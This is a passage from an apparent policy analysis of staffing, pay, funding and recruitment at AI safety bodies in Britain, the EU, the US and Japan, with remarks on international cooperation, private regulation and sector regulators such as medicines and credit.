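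Press reports from just before the Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August give slightly lower counts. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit at 36 people, and *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian tportal article based on Politico's reporting, puts it at 37. The Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 people as an addition to the Office, but they were probably the existing unit, because *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing the New York Times, still put the unit at about 40 in October.

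The Office therefore reached the size it had planned, and its critics mostly object that the plan was too small. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, says that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone, far more than the Commission had proposed. If the Commission never tried to build a larger unit, the unit's size is weak evidence that people refuse to join it.

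Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, provides better evidence of trouble. Recent job adverts offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap with AISI's maximum of about $195,000 but does not close it. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Commission staff must also be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities.

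The European Commission's next round of hiring keeps most of these rules. In July 2026, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited expressions of interest in about 40 posts, to be filled during 2027 if the budget allows. Applicants had until 8 September, so some could wait more than a year for a job. They must register in a central database and pass a multiple-choice test before the Commission can hire them. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended to a total of six. The posts are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists. The call lists ten kinds of technologist, from experts on securing model weights to forecasters, so if half the posts went to technologists, there would be an average of two for each kind.

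Leadership has been a problem too. The safety unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 until the end of 2025. According to tportal, in January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecommunications policy but had no direct experience of AI safety. AISI's directors have mostly been officials too, but it also had a chief scientist from DeepMind. Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and Transformer reported that the post was still empty the following autumn.

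The Office did recruit some strong specialists under these rules, including the Oxford AI researcher Jan Brauner, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But at least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. Pay and nationality rules seem to have slowed hiring and shrunk the pool of candidates without stopping recruitment.

Legal powers make up for some of the missing staff. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect. One set covered model safety, security and outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A few officials can send such a request, and most of the work falls to the company that has to answer it. Checking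 the answers is harder, because although a lawyer can see that a training data summary is missing, it takes an evaluator to tell whether a safety test was too easy.

### Japan's plan to catch up

Japan wants to copy the British institute and admits it is far behind. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, an April draft plan to strengthen the Japan AI Safety Institute, says the institute has been unable to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself. It had 31 staff, some of whom also held posts at other public bodies. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026).

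The Japan AI Safety Institute mainly published guides for companies. It also released a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer and a tool that checks models for harmful output. Both came out under the institute's name, but a national research institute created the dataset, and contractors including the electronics company NEC developed the tool. The Japan AI Safety Institute did not look for backdoors in models or test whether their developers had designed them to influence users' political views.

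Japan's Cabinet Office blames a lack of people and money. The institute received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, or about £1.9 million at the exchange rate the plan uses. In December 2025 the prime minister told ministers to aim for 200 staff, as in Britain. The next supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion (about £44 million) to strengthen the institute, 23 times the earlier amount.

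The plan increases staff more slowly than funding. It aims for 60 people by March 2027 and 100, half the prime minister's figure, by March 2029. Ministries would lend 13 of the new staff for one or two years, mostly to do administration, write guidelines and work on security. That leaves about 16 posts for other recruits in the growth to 60, and the institute says it is looking mainly for researchers. The governing party has proposed letting the institute pay specialists more than civil servants.

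Japan has barely tested the recruitment claim, because until recently it had neither the posts nor the money. The next two years will be a better test. If the institute spends most of the ¥8.8 billion on contractors while its research posts stay empty, Japan will be a strong example for the claim's supporters, because it is a rich country with a large technology industry.

The table lists these figures beside the British and American ones. The EU budget figure comes from Transformer, and the American headcount comes from Japan's Cabinet Office.

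| Body | Date of staff count | Staff | Technical staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | June 2026 | About 200 | More than 100 | £66 million a year |
| EU AI Office | Mid-2026 | More than 140 | Most of about 40 in the safety unit, plus an unknown number elsewhere | €46.5 million, period unclear |
| US AI Safety Institute | 2024 | About 30 | Unknown | $10 million a year |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | April 2026 | 31, some shared with other bodies | Unknown | ¥380 million for fiscal 2024, then ¥8.8 billion |

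The staff totals are not fully comparable. Transformer reported that AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, more than AISI reported ten months later, although its technical staff had grown in between. Institutes may also count secondees and part-time staff differently.

Japan's Cabinet Office puts the institutes of Singapore, Canada and South Korea in a separate group from those of Britain and the United States, which have tried to build the ability to test models inside government. The other three rely more on open-source tools and research communities, and concentrate on guidance that companies can apply. Headcount would be a poor measure of these institutes, since much of the expertise they use belongs to universities and laboratories. A low headcount also wouldn't show that they had failed to recruit, because they may never have wanted 100 evaluators.

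### What other states could copy

Some of Britain's advantages come from rules that other governments could adopt. AISI can pay an allowance on top of civil service salaries and hire researchers of almost any nationality. The EU could make similar exceptions for a few dozen technical posts, though its member states and Parliament would have to agree to change the staff rules.

Location is harder to copy. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, says that in-demand European AI experts often move to the United States or choose cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam, but not Brussels. The Commission's new posts are all in Brussels. An office in Paris would probably help, as might letting evaluators work from Amsterdam, but neither would open these posts to the many experts who are not EU citizens, and Pal thinks the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small.

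Britain also had the advantage of starting early. AISI had money and backing from the prime minister's office in 2023, when few other governments were trying to hire the same people. A government that starts now has to compete with AISI as well as the AI companies.

A small state needs as many evaluators as a large one, because the number depends on the models being tested. AISI costs about £1 a year for each person in the United Kingdom. An institute with the same budget in Norway or Finland, which have about 5.6 million people each, would cost about £12 per person. A rich country could afford that, but it might not find the staff. In an earlier invented example, 16 of an institute's 100 posts needed experts in elicitation. Ten such institutes would need 160 of these experts, a large share of the few hundred people who have trained frontier models. One or two governments can recruit enough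 of them, but ten probably cannot.

The difference between testing and regulating may also affect recruitment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that AISI's staff are not part of a regulator and that many of them may work only on advanced models. He found it hard to understand why the AI Office, which has a law to enforce, was much less ambitious. Researchers at the AI Office may have to help build legal cases or answer national authorities, which may put off some good recruits. Others may prefer to work for a body that can order a company to fix the problems they find.

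### Sharing the work between countries

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group that Britain now coordinates, could spare small states some of this effort. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and discussed best practice and the problems of testing AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They also showed one another their tools, including AISI's new playbook for engineers. The network completed its guide to automated tests at the time of the meeting.

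Five good engineers in a small country could do a lot with such tools. They could install Inspect, run its ready-made evaluations on a public model, and add tests in their own language. AISI is unlikely to write tests in Finnish or Swahili, so these would also give other members of the network something they lack. Japan has taken this approach, leading the network's work on joint testing and contributing the Japanese dataset.

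But the network cannot give its members access to unreleased models, because each institute makes its own agreements with developers. The Japan AI Safety Institute signed one with Anthropic in October 2025. Japan's Cabinet Office lists its main items as sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and exchanging views on where AI is heading. The list does not include early access to new models. A country with a much smaller market than Japan's would have less to offer a developer in return for access.

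Small states could rely on AISI's findings, but AISI can make mistakes, as it did with the settings of Zero Energy, and Britain may have reasons to keep some results secret. A country that relies on another's tests needs at least a few people who can ask how a test worked and what it left out. This is much less work than running the tests, and it could suit a university professor who works for the government one day a week.

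Hadfield and Clark offer small states a private alternative. They expect private regulators to work across the world and obtain a licence in each country. One government could also accept the results of tests that a private regulator ran on a company in another country. This may be the strongest argument for a regulatory market, because many countries would share the cost of developing a good test, and most of them could never afford it alone. But Hadfield and Clark accept that a government whose requirements differ from the dominant ones may have to pay more or do the regulating itself. A small country that wanted to avoid that expense would have to accept rules written for larger markets.

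Public bodies could share costs in the same way. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed their initiative, according to Uuk. Such a body could set its own salaries, hire people of any nationality and choose a city where AI researchers already live. The European Commission supports the idea, but the Trump administration opposes international regulation. Most frontier developers are American, so even if the new body hired good evaluators, it might not get access to unreleased models for them to test.

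### Regulators of medicines, credit and cars

Hadfield and Clark argue that discussions of AI often overlook how much it may disrupt existing regulation, such as the oversight of health care, medical devices and medicines. The United States and Britain have mainly left these problems to the regulator in each field. In the EU, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The AI Act's high-risk uses include deciding who gets a job, a school place, a loan or a public benefit. Enforcement therefore requires knowledge in many offices across 27 countries.

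AISI's tests would not replace these regulators' work. Suppose a hospital buys a program, built on a frontier model, that warns doctors when a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. AISI might report that the underlying model refuses to help with weapons, but the medical regulator needs to know what share of sepsis cases the program misses. Patients with a certain kidney disease might account for 5 per cent of those cases. If the program misses 20 per cent of their cases and 3 per cent of the rest, it misses 3.85 per cent overall. That rate may look acceptable unless somebody checks the kidney patients separately.

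Finding that problem takes medical and statistical knowledge, which medicines regulators have in plenty. But they may have nobody who knows how a language model can fail, or who would ask whether the developer has replaced the underlying model since the trial. The American road safety regulator has a similar gap. It crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, as the Associated Press describes, so government staff already test a complex product and set standards for it. But a crash test measures how well a car protects people, not whether its software will recognise a cyclist at night.

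In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined whether American agencies could carry out four popular proposals: requiring developers to disclose information, and registering, licensing and auditing AI models. All four require more than a law. Disclosure, for example, works only if an agency knows what to ask for and can verify the answers. For auditing, Guha and colleagues found "no agency well-positioned or resourced" to do the work. They were also wary of leaving it to outside auditors, whose independence and accuracy are hard to guarantee.

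Hadfield and Clark were writing around the time of President Biden's AI order of October 2023, before the American institute had hired anyone, so their judgement may be out of date. They report that the order also told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. An official with that title could coordinate policy well and still be unable to audit a model. A better measure of a regulator's expertise would be the number of its staff who can examine an AI product without the company's help.

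Guha and colleagues also argue that some risks of AI are easier to control with rules that are not about AI, which would reduce the number of AI experts a government needs. If language models made it easier to design a dangerous virus, for example, stricter control of laboratories and suppliers might do more good than licensing models. Governments have long employed the biologists and inspectors needed for that work.

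The AI specialists regulators need are often less scarce than AISI's. A financial regulator that checks credit scoring needs a good statistician who understands machine learning. That person would probably otherwise work at a bank, rather than earn $1 million a year in shares at a frontier developer. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would count as good in almost any other sector. The number of specialists needed is the bigger difficulty. If each of the 27 EU countries had five authorities with AI duties, and each authority needed four specialists, the total would be 540, more than thirteen times the size of the AI Office's safety unit.

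Institutes can offer some help. According to the European Commission, the EU has a board of national representatives for sharing technical and regulatory expertise. The American institute has agreed to help the government's central buyer test AI products. Help can also go the other way. The EU's cyber security agency supports the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to Claude Mythos.

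Japan has the most promising arrangement for ordinary regulators. Its institute has working groups on health care and robotics, and the health and transport ministries are among the 12 that take part. Five of the 13 officials it wants to borrow would work on guidelines and certification for fields such as health care, finance and education. When the officials return after a year or two, their ministries would have somebody who has worked beside AI researchers. Short stays weaken a testing team, but here they would spread the institute's knowledge. However, 13 officials is only about one per ministry, and the institute has struggled to run its own tests, so it may not yet have much to teach them.

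The expertise-gap premise is therefore weakest for frontier testing in a large, rich state that is willing to change its hiring rules. Most small states probably could not build a full testing team, but they could employ a few people to judge the work of others. The premise is hardest to dismiss for regulation across the whole economy, where AISI's hiring record is least relevant. Hadfield and Clark's scheme would also save the most staff there, because there are so many hospitals, banks and employers to oversee. But the skills needed are more common and the salaries more competitive, so many of these regulators may be short of AI specialists because they have not been given the money to hire them.
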